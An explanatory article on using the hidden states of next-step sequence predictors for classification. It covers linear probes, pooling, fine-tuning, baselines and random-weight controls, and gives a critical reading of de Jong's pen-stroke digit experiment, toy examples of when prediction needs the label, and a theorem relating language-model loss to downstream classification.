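# Using a next-step predictor's internal features to classify whole sequences

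## How a sequence predictor is turned into a classifier

Next-step prediction trains a neural network on unlabelled sequences. The network reads a sequence one element at a time and, at each step, guesses the next element, such as the next word of a text, the next sample of a recording, or the next reading from a sensor. Sequence classification means reading a whole sequence and giving it one label, such as the language of a text or the speaker in a recording. Because unlabelled sequences are usually easier to get than labels, researchers have long tried to build classifiers out of networks that learned only to predict.

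For example, a network might be trained without labels to predict the next note in several thousand folk tunes, with each note given as a pitch and a length, and then used to sort tunes into waltzes and marches. A waltz has three beats to the bar and a march usually has two or four, and a network that predicts notes well probably has to track the beat somehow. If it does, the numbers inside the network after a waltz should differ from those after a march, and a very simple classifier could detect the difference. This might fail if the last three or four notes are enough for decent predictions and the network never tracks the beat, or if the label hardly affects the next note, such as the county where someone collected the tune.

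### What the network computes

A recurrent network carries a hidden state, a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, from one step to the next. At step t it combines the old state with the new element:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function f is the same at every step. In the plainest version, found in course notes such as *Dedicated neural-network architectures*, the network multiplies the old state and the new input by two matrices of learned weights, adds the results and squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. An output layer then turns $h_t$ into a probability for every possible next element. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the next-step loss:

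$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t)$$

The loss for a step is 0.69 if the network gave probability 0.5 to the note that came next, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. For continuous measurements, the loss is calculated the same way from a probability density.

The loss has no term for class labels such as waltz or march, but it forces everything the predictions need from the past through $h_t$, because the output layer has no other input. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) describes this effect in a small recurrent network trained on strings from a finite-state grammar, a set of rules that produces strings by moving between a fixed number of states. Clustering the hidden states showed that they held information about the whole path through the string, to the extent that it was relevant to prediction. This limit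 matters for classification because a sequence's true label may have no bearing on the next step.

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the training signal shrinks as it passes back through many steps. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a second vector, the cell state, which serves as a memory. It also adds gates, which are learned values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the memory to keep, how much new material to write into it and how much to output. This design gives information and the training signal a more direct path across many steps.

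A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, computes a weighted mix of all earlier steps directly instead of carrying one state forward. It still produces a vector at every step, also called a hidden state, which a classifier can use in much the same way.

### Ways of making the switch

The simplest method leaves the network unchanged and trains a linear classifier on the final hidden state $h_T$ that the network produces for each labelled tune. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called such a classifier a probe and compared it to a thermometer, because it takes a measurement without influencing the model. The probe computes softmax($Wh_T + b$), which for two classes amounts to comparing a weighted sum of the entries of $h_T$ with a threshold. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get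 stuck in a poor local solution.

A good score from a linear probe shows that the label was already easy to read from the network's hidden state. It does not show that the network added information about the label. Alain and Bengio point to the data processing inequality, which says that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z can hold no more information about X than Y does. Everything the hidden state holds about the beat was therefore already in the notes, but the network can put that information into a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, which a person could recognize in time to escape if it were shown as a picture but not if it were printed as raw bytes. A good score also does not show that the network relied on the label when predicting, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats as a main limitation of the method. A bad score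 shows even less, since the label might be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

The last state is not always the best input for a classifier, because next-step training trains $h_T$ to predict what follows the final note, which is often nothing or the start of another tune. Pooling instead uses the states of all steps, usually by taking the mean or maximum of each hidden number over the sequence. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) compared these approaches in LSTMs that read text in both directions, padding film reviews with irrelevant Wikipedia sentences at test time. The LSTM without pooling lost the most accuracy when the review was in the middle, with padding at both ends. Mean pooling also lost a lot of accuracy, plausibly because it gives every step equal weight, whereas max pooling held up well.

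Maini and colleagues trained their LSTMs on the labels, so some of pooling's advantage came from a better training signal to the middle of the text. That part of the advantage disappears with frozen features, which come from a network whose weights stay fixed. The position problem may well remain. A pooled probe also supports a slightly weaker conclusion than a probe on the last state. It shows that the label was easy to read from the states taken together, but not that the network retained that information until the last state. If each state mostly reflects the current note, the mean of all the states is little more than a tally of the notes, which may be enough to classify the tunes.

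Fine-tuning continues training the network's own weights on the labelled examples, together with a new output layer. It usually gives better accuracy than a probe on data like the training data, but it is much weaker evidence about the pretrained features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss and differ only in their starting weights. Success shows that the pretrained weights were a good starting point, which they can be for uninteresting reasons.

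The gains from fine-tuning a pretrained model do not necessarily come from its learned features. In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) trained a 60-million-parameter transformer on artificial tasks, such as copying a string of random tokens while dropping the repeats. They then kept only the mean and standard deviation of each block of weights and drew new random weights to match, so no learned features survived. Fine-tuning from those weights on six tasks, including summarisation and code translation, closed on average 39% of the gap between an ordinary random start and a model pretrained on natural language. The natural-language model had learned to fill gaps in text, not to predict the next token, but the same caution applies to next-token predictors. *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (2021) reports a similar finding. BERT,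 another gap-filling model trained on text, mostly beat training from scratch after fine-tuning on sequences that were not text.

Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy on data unlike the labelled examples. In image classifiers, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy on familiar data, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but only 59% on data from a shifted source, compared with 66% for the probe. They argue that training changes the features only along directions present in the labelled examples, and the new output layer adapts to the changed features. Inputs that point in other directions keep their old features, which no longer suit that layer. A tune classifier fine-tuned on Irish tunes could therefore do worse on Polish ones than a linear probe would. In their experiments, fitting the probe first and fine-tuning from there removed most of the problem.

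The remaining option is to train on both losses together, $L = L_{class} + \beta L_{next}$, where β sets the weight of next-step prediction. de Jong (2016), in *Incremental sequence learning*, tried this on handwritten digits stored as pen strokes and found no advantage over the classification loss alone. An improvement would have shown that the two tasks can usefully share weights, but not that training on prediction alone makes the label readable from the network's features, because the labels influence the weights throughout training.

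### Three comparisons that a claim of transfer needs

Suppose a linear probe on the tune network labels 90% of new tunes correctly, in a collection with equal numbers of waltzes and marches. Belinkov asks whether a similar made-up score, 87.8, is high or low. We can't tell without a comparison, and we need three to claim that next-step training helped.

The from-scratch baseline trains the same network on the labels alone, starting from random weights. It tests whether pretraining adds anything beyond what the network can learn from the labels. The random-weight control applies the same probe to an untrained copy of the network, which measures how much of the probe's performance comes from the architecture alone. The last comparison is with a strong method built for the task without pretraining. For tunes, that might be a program that measures how regularly the long notes fall.

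All the accuracies in this table are invented. Each row after the first changes a single number.

| Probe on pretrained network | From-scratch baseline | Random-weight control | Strong method without pretraining | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 62% | 86% | Next-step training made the label easy to read, and the classifier is worth having |
| 90% | **94%** | 62% | 86% | The label is easy to read, but training on the labels alone works better |
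| 90% | 80% | **89%** | 86% | The architecture did nearly all the work |
| 90% | 80% | 62% | **97%** | Transfer is real, but it is not the way to sort tunes |

With few labelled tunes, the untrained network with a probe in the third row could easily beat the same network fully trained on the labels. Full training fits every weight in the network and may overfit, while the probe fits only a few hundred numbers. A probe on a pretrained network therefore differs from the from-scratch baseline in both the pretraining and the number of weights to fit, so beating the baseline does not show which was responsible. Comparing it with the random-weight control does, because the control keeps the small probe and removes the pretraining.

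Real results are just as mixed. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Next Token Perception Score*, fitted linear probes to the mean-pooled states of six language models and trained the same architectures from scratch on each of 12 datasets. With Qwen2-1.5B, the probe did better on film-review sentiment (85.6% against 73.5%) but worse on recognising emotions (69.0% against 88.3%). Both methods passed 99% on sorting requests by intent, a task too easy to separate them. Pretraining is not always better with fine-tuning either. Balestriero and Huang (2024), in *For Perception Tasks*, found that large language models trained from random weights came close to fine-tuned pretrained ones on tasks of this kind, and sometimes beat them.

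A comparison with a model trained from scratch is informative only if that baseline was trained well. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) gives an example involving language models that are first trained on synthetic data. With the original scheme for setting the initial random weights, the synthetic training improved perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction error, by 5.4%. A better scheme improved both models, but it improved the baseline more, and the gap closed. Too few training steps or an untuned learning rate can also weaken the baseline and create a misleading gap.

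Random-weight controls matter because even untrained networks can produce useful features. An untrained recurrent network still mixes each new element into its state, so the state depends on the earlier elements and their order. It also spreads the input over many dimensions in a nonlinear way, which tends to make classes easier to separate with a linear classifier. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, found random sentence encoders less than two points behind trained ones on average, and recommend a randomly initialised copy of the encoder as a standard baseline. The control needs as many features as the trained encoder, since a longer vector gives the probe more features to use. Researchers also have to decide which weights to randomise. Wieting and Kiela kept pretrained word vectors underneath their random encoders, so their control isolates the encoder's contribution.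 *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) instead compares current language models with copies whose weights are all random, and runs the same procedure on both.

A quicker check is to shuffle the training labels and fit the probe again. If the probe still scores well above chance, something is wrong with the set-up. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) pairs this check with a classifier that uses only the surface text. For many text tasks, this kind of classifier is also a sensible first candidate for the strong method.

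A transformer can classify sequences much more accurately if it is trained as a next-step predictor before being fine-tuned. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) tests this on the Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 steps. A transformer trained from scratch averages 53.66%. When the same transformer is first trained to predict the next token on the task's own training data and then fine-tuned, the average rises to 81.81%. Extra data cannot explain the gain, because the pretraining used none. S4, an architecture designed for long sequences, still does better, reaching 86.09% with no pretraining. That comparison is a little unfair to the transformers, which kept to an older and smaller configuration. Larger transformers pretrained to fill gaps instead of predicting the next token averaged 86.21%, about the same as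 S4. The 28-point gain suggests that next-step training teaches a transformer something useful, but someone choosing a classifier in 2023 could reasonably have used S4 and skipped the pretraining.

### Classifying by prediction error

There is an older way to get a classifier out of prediction, and it never looks at the hidden state. Train one predictor on waltzes only and another on marches only. Run a new tune through both, add up the next-step loss of each, and choose the class whose predictor did better:

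$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_c \sum_t -\log p_c(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

If both classes are equally common, this is essentially Bayes' rule: choose the class under which the tune was most probable.

Petridis and Kehagias (1996), in *A Recurrent Network Implementation of Time Series Classification*, built a classifier from a bank of predictive modules and a decision module. The decision module keeps a running credit for each predictor, and the one that best predicts the observed series gets the highest credit. They proved that the credits converge to the correct values with probability one. Because the credits are updated at each step, the method can also follow a series that switches from one source to another partway through. Kehagias and Petridis (1997), in *Time-Series Segmentation Using Predictive Modular Neural Networks*, used the method to segment unlabeled series, with an algorithm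 that discovers the sources and trains one predictor for each.

Several classes can share one predictor instead of each having its own. Gupta, McAvoy and Phegley (2000), in *Classification of temporal sequences via prediction using the simple recurrent neural network*, trained a single recurrent network on all the classes and gave each class its own initial state.

The supervised version needs labels before its predictors are trained. Sorting the same tunes by county later means training new predictors, or at least new initial states, whereas the hidden-state method needs only another small probe. Prediction error also includes features that may be unrelated to the beat. A predictor that happens to be better at ornaments or unusual keys has a lower total loss on every tune that has them, but a probe can give such features zero weight.

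In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared hidden features with log probability within the same networks, using one general language model at a time rather than one per class. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token, using 50,000 sentences from existing text collections and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The alternative score was the average log probability the model gave each token. The probe was better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on three English benchmarks, even though natural mistakes rarely look like the damaged sentences it was trained on. Log probability was better at separating pairs of grammatical sentences in which one describes something implausible. An implausible sentence almost by definition contains unlikely words, and next-step loss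 measures how unlikely the words are. Grammatical sentences about unusual things can also be improbable, so total loss is a poor guide to whether they are grammatical.

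## Handwritten digits read as pen strokes

De Jong first trained a recurrent network to predict the pen movements that trace a handwritten digit, then retrained the whole network to name the digit. The pretrained network reached 96.0% accuracy, and it learned faster and ended up more accurate than an identical network that started from random weights. De Jong concludes that the internal state built up for prediction also helps to recognise the digit. That is probably true, but the experiment supports a weaker claim than it first seems to.

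### From images to pen movements

MNIST is a widely used collection of 70,000 small scanned images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The images do not record how the pen moved, so de Jong wrote a program to work out a path. It reduces each image to black and white, thins the lines to a width of one pixel, and looks for an efficient route through the remaining pixels, as in the travelling salesman problem. Each step of the route has four numbers: the horizontal movement dx, the vertical movement dy, a marker that is 1 at the last point of a stroke, where the pen lifts, and another that is 1 at the last point of the digit.

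De Jong's page for the data set, *MNIST digits stroke sequence data*, includes an example of a 6 that begins as follows. The last column gives the pen's position, the sum of the movements so far.

| dx | dy | End of stroke | End of digit | Pen position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 | (18, 4) |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (17, 5) |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (16, 5) |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (15, 6) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (15, 7) |

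Positions are measured in pixels from the top left corner, and y grows downwards. The pen therefore starts near the top and moves down and to the left, one pixel at a time. An average digit takes about 40 steps. The longest takes 117, according to *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), which reuses the data.

The program's route can differ from the way people write. In one 4, it draws the left part and the crossbar, continues down the lower half of the right-hand line, and then goes up to fill in the top half. Most people would lift the pen and draw that line in one stroke. De Jong wanted consistency more than realism, so that similar images would give similar sequences. That consistency probably makes the task easier than it would be with real pen strokes, because people differ in where they start a digit and which direction they draw it.

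### The predictor

The network reads the four numbers at each step and passes them through two LSTM layers of 200 units each. Its outputs then describe a probability distribution over the next movement, built from 17 Gaussian (bell-shaped) components:

$$p(dx, dy \mid h_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{17} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}\big((dx, dy);\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k\big)$$

Each component has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ given by two means, and a spread $\Sigma_k$ given by two standard deviations and a correlation. Together, the components use 102 outputs, and two more outputs predict the end-of-stroke and end-of-digit markers. De Jong ignores another ten outputs, one for each digit, until the switch to classification.

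A mixture suits pen strokes because a stroke can often continue in more than one sensible way. Eyjolfsdottir, Branson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Recurrent Representations for Hierarchical Behavior Modeling*, point out that a model which must predict a single movement will predict the average of the possible ones, which may be a movement that nobody makes. A 2 and a 3, for example, both usually start at the upper left, arch over to the right and come down. The 2 then runs on towards the bottom left, while the 3 turns in towards the middle and swings out again. Before the two digits diverge, a good forecast has to spread its probability over both continuations. If the arch already gives some clue about which digit is coming, a network that detects it can shift the mixture weights towards the likelier continuation and lower its loss.

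This is de Jong's reason for expecting a good predictor to carry information about the digit, and it is one case of a more general argument about when prediction requires the label. The argument is strongest at the forks. Once the pen has turned, the last few movements may be enough to predict the next one, and the digit's identity may hardly matter again until the network has to predict where the pen stops.

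de Jong trained the predictor on growing prefixes, a method the paper calls incremental sequence learning. Training starts with only the first two points of each sequence. When the training error drops below 4 pixels, the length doubles, and it goes on doubling until the network is reading complete digits. The error here is the root mean square error, or RMSE, of the predicted movement. The thinking is that a network must summarise the past in order to predict what comes later, and that summarising four movements is easier to learn than summarising forty.

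On a subset of 10,000 training and 5,000 test digits, training on growing prefixes matched the best test error of ordinary training after processing one-twentieth as many pen movements. De Jong also reports a 74% lower test error. This agrees with the table of best values, where the error falls from 7.82 to 2.06, but the running text gives average errors of 3.9 and 1.5, a 62% reduction. The paper does not explain the difference, so it is safer to say that the error fell by more than half. This error measures the prediction of pen movements and does not directly measure digit classification.

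Some of the speed-up came from batch size. A batch of 50 two-point sequences contains very few movements, so the network updates its weights far more often per movement. When de Jong compensated by starting with batches of 1,000 two-point sequences, the speed-up shrank, but the final error was still lower. The advantage of growing prefixes disappeared when de Jong replaced the LSTM layers with feed-forward layers, which have no memory of earlier movements. De Jong concludes that the method works by helping the network learn to summarise the past.

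The feed-forward runs also show that training a recurrent network on next-step prediction does not guarantee a useful summary of what came before. Under ordinary training, the memoryless feed-forward network eventually predicted new digits better than the recurrent one. It also did so under two other curricula, one that gradually added digit classes and one that gradually added training sequences. Only the recurrent network trained on growing prefixes beat its memoryless counterpart. The other recurrent networks could have used the earlier part of each digit, but it did not help them on new digits. They had only 10,000 training digits, and more data might have helped.

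For classification, de Jong used a stronger predictor, trained with growing prefixes on all 60,000 training digits. Its root-mean-square error (RMSE) on the test set was 0.972, or about one pixel. Most movements are only about one pixel long, so a network that always predicted no movement might not do much worse. de Jong raises this concern and answers it by feeding the network its own output as the next input. The network then produces long sequences that look like digits, which a network predicting no movement could not do. The RMSE is also sensitive to rare large misses. If 39 out of 40 forecasts were perfect and the last, a jump to a new stroke, missed by six pixels, the error would already be 0.95.

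### The switch to classification

To turn the predictor into a classifier, de Jong kept the inputs and both LSTM layers and began training the ten digit outputs. The class loss had a weight of 10, and the next-step loss was either kept with a weight of 1 or removed. The network outputs a probability for each digit after every step, but only the output after the second-last step is used as the classification, because the predictor made its last prediction there.

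Two of the four runs started from the predictor's weights, one trained on the class loss alone and the other on both losses. The other two started from random weights, but two versions of the paper differ on how they were trained. In the copy on de Jong's website, both used the class loss alone and differed only in whether the network still had its outputs for pen movements, which matches the chart legend in that copy. A later version describes one of the two as training on both losses. The discrepancy does not affect the main comparison, but it matters a great deal for what the experiment can show about joint training.

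Both pretrained runs learned faster than the runs from scratch and reached higher accuracy. Keeping the next-step loss made no visible difference. The paper gives the 96.0% as a number but shows the from-scratch results only as curves, so the exact size of the gain is hard to determine. It also doesn't mention repeating this experiment, although the earlier comparisons of training methods average over ten runs. De Jong's published code includes parameter files for only the first three experiments, so the transfer result is harder to reproduce than the others.

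The network's classification changes as it reads more of the sequence. For one written 0, de Jong found that the most likely digit was 4 while the pen drew the downward curve, 6 after the lowest point, and 0 only at the very end. For a 3, the most likely digit went from 7 to 2 and settled on 3 after 20 points, which fits the idea that a 2 and a 3 look alike at first. For a 9, the most likely digit was 5 for most of the sequence and changed to 9 only in the last few points.

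These guesses don't show what the predictor alone has learned, because they come from a network already trained on labels. De Jong has that network classify the digit after every step. Jhaveri and Shah (2026), in *SketchMamba*, found that this kind of step-by-step training greatly improves guesses made during the drawing. Their network reads sketches of 58 kinds of object and uses a single hidden state both to predict the next pen movement and to name the object. Accuracy averaged over the course of the drawing, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.706 when the class loss was applied at every step and 0.074 when it was applied only at the end. Accuracy on the finished sketch was about 94.9% in both cases.

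Next-step prediction evidently does not produce a readable running guess of the digit by itself. The earlier states may still have contained the class, since the classifier was trained only on final states. A separate probe trained on half-finished sketches might have done much better.

### Why the pretrained network did better

Extra data cannot explain the difference between de Jong's pretrained network and the baseline trained from scratch. Like Amos and colleagues, de Jong used the same examples for prediction and classification, so the baseline saw all 60,000 digits that the pretrained network saw. It lacked only the earlier training on prediction.

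De Jong retrained all of the predictor's weights on the class loss, including roughly 485,000 in the two LSTM layers at the layer sizes given in the paper, so the result does not show that the predictor already had features for digits. Pretraining may have supplied a state that already separated a 2 from a 3. It may instead have supplied something simpler, such as weights of a suitable size for inputs measured in pixels, or gates already set to hold information for 40 steps. The simpler explanation is hard to dismiss because Wu and colleagues found that random weights with the right mean and spread can capture part of the benefit of pretraining.

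A linear probe on the frozen predictor would have taken little compute, with only 2,010 weights to fit to the 200 numbers in the top layer. It would have needed a random-weight control, because the sequences are short and the first step gives the position where the digit starts, so even an untrained network might do quite well. de Jong ran neither the probe nor the control, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the digit was easy to read from the predictor before the labels were introduced.

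The comparison also leaves out pretraining. The network needed about 70 million steps of classification training, or some 29 passes through the training digits, to reach 96.0%. The chart of the predictor's training runs to about 300 million steps, more than four times as many. A baseline with the same total budget would have trained on the labels for around 370 million steps. It might have levelled off long before then, or started to overfit, but without that run, the comparison only shows that classification training is faster once the predictor exists. That is useful to someone who already has a predictor, but it is a poor reason to train one from scratch.

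The pretrained network was also trained on growing prefixes, starting with short sequences, and the from-scratch classifiers apparently were not, so part of the benefit could come from the order of training rather than the prediction task. Two more runs could separate these effects, one training a classifier from scratch on growing prefixes and the other transferring from a predictor trained in the ordinary way. The second would be especially interesting because the ordinary predictors used their memory so badly on the smaller data set.

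The gain may not have been very large, whatever its cause. In *Compression Through Time*, Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026) trained far smaller LSTMs on the same pen-stroke data using the labels alone. Each layer had 10 units that could output only −1 or 1. One layer averaged about 91% accuracy and two layers about 94%. These results are not directly comparable with de Jong's, because Kopp and colleagues dropped digits with more than three strokes, resampled every sequence to 38 steps and left the worst tenth of their runs out of the average. But if 20 such restricted units can reach 94% without pretraining, a carefully trained network with 400 ordinary units should have a good chance of getting close to 96%, so de Jong's baseline may have been weak.

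The comparisons also leave out a strong method built for the task. De Jong rightly warns against comparing 96.0% with results on the original MNIST images, because the pen strokes hold much less information and don't record how thick or dark the lines were. But it would be easy to redraw the strokes as thin-lined images and give those to an ordinary image classifier, which would then have the same information except for the order of the strokes. Image classifiers had passed 99% on the original digits well before 2016, so I expect this would be hard to beat.

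Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues provide better evidence about the features themselves. They trained a recurrent network on real whiteboard handwriting to predict only the next pen movement, without labels, and then plotted its hidden states in two dimensions, keeping similar states close together. Characters clustered most clearly in the middle and upper layers of the part of the network that reads the input. Writer identity stood out very clearly at the top of the part that generates the prediction, and stroke length showed up in the lowest layers.

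So a network can learn to represent both the character and the writer from prediction alone. The clusters are weaker evidence than a probe's accuracy on new data, and an untrained network might show some of them too. The architecture also mattered. This network has direct connections between its reading and generating parts at every level, which let low-level details bypass the upper layers. When Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues removed those connections but kept the same training task, leaving something close to a standard six-layer recurrent network, writer identity no longer appeared in any hidden state. De Jong's network, a plain stack of two layers, is closer to this second design, although he needed to label the character, not the writer.

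### Training on both losses at once

de Jong reports that learning prediction and classification together brings no advantage, whether the network starts from pretrained or random weights. Hüsken and Stagge (2003), in *Recurrent neural networks for time series classification*, had reported the opposite: learning to predict alongside learning to classify made training faster and improved results on new sequences.

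The two findings may not conflict. If the website copy of de Jong's paper describes the runs correctly, the only network trained on both losses had already trained on prediction for some 300 million steps. Such a network has little left to gain from more prediction training, and keeping the next-step loss mainly preserves its ability to predict. Hüsken and Stagge's claim concerns a network that learns both tasks together. Testing it requires training a network on both losses from random weights, and it is unclear whether de Jong did this.

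If de Jong did make such a run, the number of labels could explain the difference. Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues varied the share of available labels from 3% to 100% in their experiments on fruit flies and handwriting, and predicting motion as a side task helped most when labels were scarce. De Jong had a label for each of 60,000 digits, which leaves less for a side task to add. However, in the fly and handwriting experiments, only the network that predicted motion could also train on unlabelled sequences, so some of its advantage must come from seeing more data. Extra data could not explain a difference in de Jong's set-up.

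The short sequences may also have limited how much the next-step loss could help. *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses* (2018) reports that a second loss helps recurrent classifiers on sequences of up to 16,000 steps, partly because the main training signal no longer has to travel back through the whole sequence. De Jong's digits take about 40 steps, which LSTMs handle well, and the network already had to classify the digit after every step. The extra signal would help much more in a plain recurrent network trained on long sequences with a single label at the end.

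Network size could also matter. Kopp and colleagues found that their small LSTMs, trained on labels alone, discard information over the last steps of a digit as the states within each class become more similar. This forgetting tends to spread to earlier steps, where the network still needs the information. Among their one-layer networks on the pen-stroke data, those that kept more information on average were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. In the two-layer networks, the correlation was weak and could have been due to chance. A next-step loss discourages this forgetting because predicting the next pen movement requires details that classifying the digit does not. That might help a very small network and make no difference to one with 400 units. Nobody has tested this directly on the digits, and the opposite is also possible because a small network has less capacity for two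 tasks.

Finally, de Jong tried only one weighting of the losses, 10 to 1 in favor of the class loss. The value of a side task often depends on its weight, so a different ratio could have helped or hurt. Jhaveri and Shah also leave open whether the prediction task helps the classifier, because they train on both tasks throughout and never try training without the prediction loss.

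## When predicting the next step requires knowing the label

De Jong expected a good pen-stroke predictor to encode some information about the digit, because this helps when a stroke could continue as either a 2 or a 3. Nobody knows how much it helps with real digits, because the true probabilities of the next pen movement are unknown. With an artificial source, those probabilities are known, so we can use simple arithmetic to work out what information about the label the best possible predictor needs.

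### A label that fixes the forecast

Two sources, A and B, each emit a 0 or a 1 at every step. Source A emits a 1 with probability 0.8, and source B does so with probability 0.2. One source, chosen with equal probability, produces the whole sequence, and the label is which source produced it.

Suppose the sequence begins 1, 1, 0. Source A produces this opening with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and source B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. A is four times as likely as B, so the probability of A is now 0.8. The probability that the next element is a 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If q is the probability of A at any point, the best forecast for a 1 is

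$$p = 0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

We can also calculate the class probability q from the ideal forecast p, since q = (p − 0.2)/0.6. A network that makes ideal forecasts must therefore carry the class probability in its hidden state.

A linear classifier can also identify the more likely source from the hidden state. Source A is more likely exactly when the predicted probability of a 1 is above 0.5. An ordinary output layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and converts it to a probability, which is above 0.5 exactly when the sum is positive. The network's output layer is therefore a linear classifier for the source, and a probe could copy its weights. No classifier could do better, because this one always picks the more likely source. It is right about 90% of the time after three steps and 99% after eleven.

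The network only needs to track how many more 1s than 0s have appeared, because each 1 multiplies the odds of A by four and each 0 divides them by four. A predictor that ignores the past forecasts 0.5 and loses 1 bit per step (the 0.69 in the earlier loss formula, converted to base-2 logarithms), while one given the source loses 0.72 bits. On long sequences, a network that learns to track the difference between the counts therefore cuts its loss by more than a quarter.

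### Labels that next-step training can miss

Suppose the sequence is flips of a fair coin and the label is their parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A program with one bit of memory can track this label perfectly. But the next flip is a 1 with probability 0.5 whatever came before, so the ideal forecast never changes and the ideal predictor needs no memory. A network that tracks parity and a network that ignores its input can both reach the lowest possible loss of 1 bit per step. More data or a larger network would not help. If a probe did find parity in the hidden states, next-step training would not be the cause.

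A small change to the source makes parity matter. Suppose it repeatedly emits two new random bits followed by their parity. A network can then predict every third bit perfectly, but only if it has kept the previous two bits or their parity. The label matters only if it affects something the network will have to predict, but this can come later than the next step.

A label can also affect every step and still barely help prediction. If source A instead emits a 1 with probability 0.51 and source B with probability 0.49, knowing the source saves about 0.0003 bits per step, roughly a thousandth of the saving in the first example. Even a predictor that knew the source from the start would save only 2.9 bits over 10,000 steps.

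Yet the source is easy to identify from the whole sequence. In 10,000 steps, source A produces 5,100 ones on average and source B 4,900, each with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,000 is two standard deviations from either average, so guessing A above that count and B below it is right about 98% of the time. Evidence about the label adds up over the sequence, but the training loss is an average over steps.

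In principle, training favours a network that counts, but a difference of 0.0003 bits could easily be lost in the random fluctuations of training, or the network might use its limited capacity for patterns that save more bits. Even after 100 steps, the count identifies the source only about 58% of the time, so a network trained on short excerpts would gain even less from counting. The county label in the folk-tune example could be of this kind if singers in one place slightly preferred certain notes. Training a network to predict further ahead can change what it needs to remember. The speech experiments described later test this.

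### What the theorems guarantee

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) extends the first example to text. It starts from the idea that many classification tasks can be reframed as sentence completion. For example, one can classify a film review as positive or negative by comparing the probabilities that a smiling or a frowning emoticon comes next. Adding a prompt such as "This movie is" makes more words informative, including "good" and "boring".

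To make this precise, they take the list of true next-word probabilities after a text, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. They call a two-class task (τ, B)-natural if some linear classifier on that list, with no weight larger than B in size, has a classification loss of at most τ. One loss that fits the theorem is the hinge loss, which is 0 for a correct answer with a score of at least 1 and is 1 when the score is 0. Their theorem concerns any language model whose next-word loss is within ε of the best possible. A linear classifier on that model's own next-word probabilities can achieve

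$$\text{classification loss} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

The remaining quantity, γ, measures how well the pretraining text covers the task. It is 1 if the task's texts have the same distribution as the pretraining text, and 0.001 if they make up a thousandth of it.

The proof takes the classifier that works on the true probabilities and applies it to the model's probabilities. When the excess loss is small, the two sets of probabilities are close on average. The square root appears because the gap between them shrinks only as the square root of the excess loss. Dividing by γ covers the worst case, in which the model makes all its errors on the task's texts.

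In the two-source examples, the theorem gives a useful guarantee for the easy label, where the sources are strong, but not for the hard one, where they are weak. Once a sequence is long enough for the source to be nearly certain, the ideal probabilities of a 1 and a 0 differ by 0.6 for the strong sources and by 0.02 for the weak ones. To turn those differences into scores of 1 and −1, a classifier needs weights of about 1.7 for the strong sources and 50 for the weak ones. If a model's excess loss is 0.0002 nats (0.0003 bits) and γ is 1, the bound allows at most 0.03 of added classification loss for the strong sources. For the weak sources it allows up to 1, which is the loss of a classifier that gives every sequence a score of 0. The bound for the weak sources is not too loose, because a model that always forecasts 0.5 has exactly this excess loss and its forecasts contain no information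 about the source. Parity is not a natural task at all, since no classifier can separate two classes using forecasts that never vary.

For real text, the theorem is more useful as an explanation than as a numerical guarantee. If B is 10 and γ is 0.1, the second term falls to 0.1 only when the model is within 0.000005 of the best possible loss, and nobody knows the best possible loss for natural language.

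The theorem is also about the model's output probabilities, whereas people usually train probes on the hidden state. Saunshi and colleagues prove a second version for a shorter set of features, the average of the model's word vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. They extend that result to the hidden state only by assuming a particular mathematical form for the output layer's normalising term. Under that assumption, the averaged word vectors would be an exact linear function of the hidden state. In GPT-2, an early next-word model from OpenAI, the best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the averaged vectors' squared size unexplained, depending on the dataset.

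The accuracies below come from their experiments with a small version of GPT-2, without prompts. Every row except the last is for a linear classifier trained on frozen features.

| Features | Sentiment of film-review sentences (2 classes) | News topic (4 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 87.5% | 90.7% |
| Average word vector, weighted by prediction | 83.3% | 84.6% |
| Probabilities of at most 30 relevant words | 82.6% | 83.8% |
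| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| Random mixtures of all the probabilities | 67.5% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 91.4% | 94.5% |

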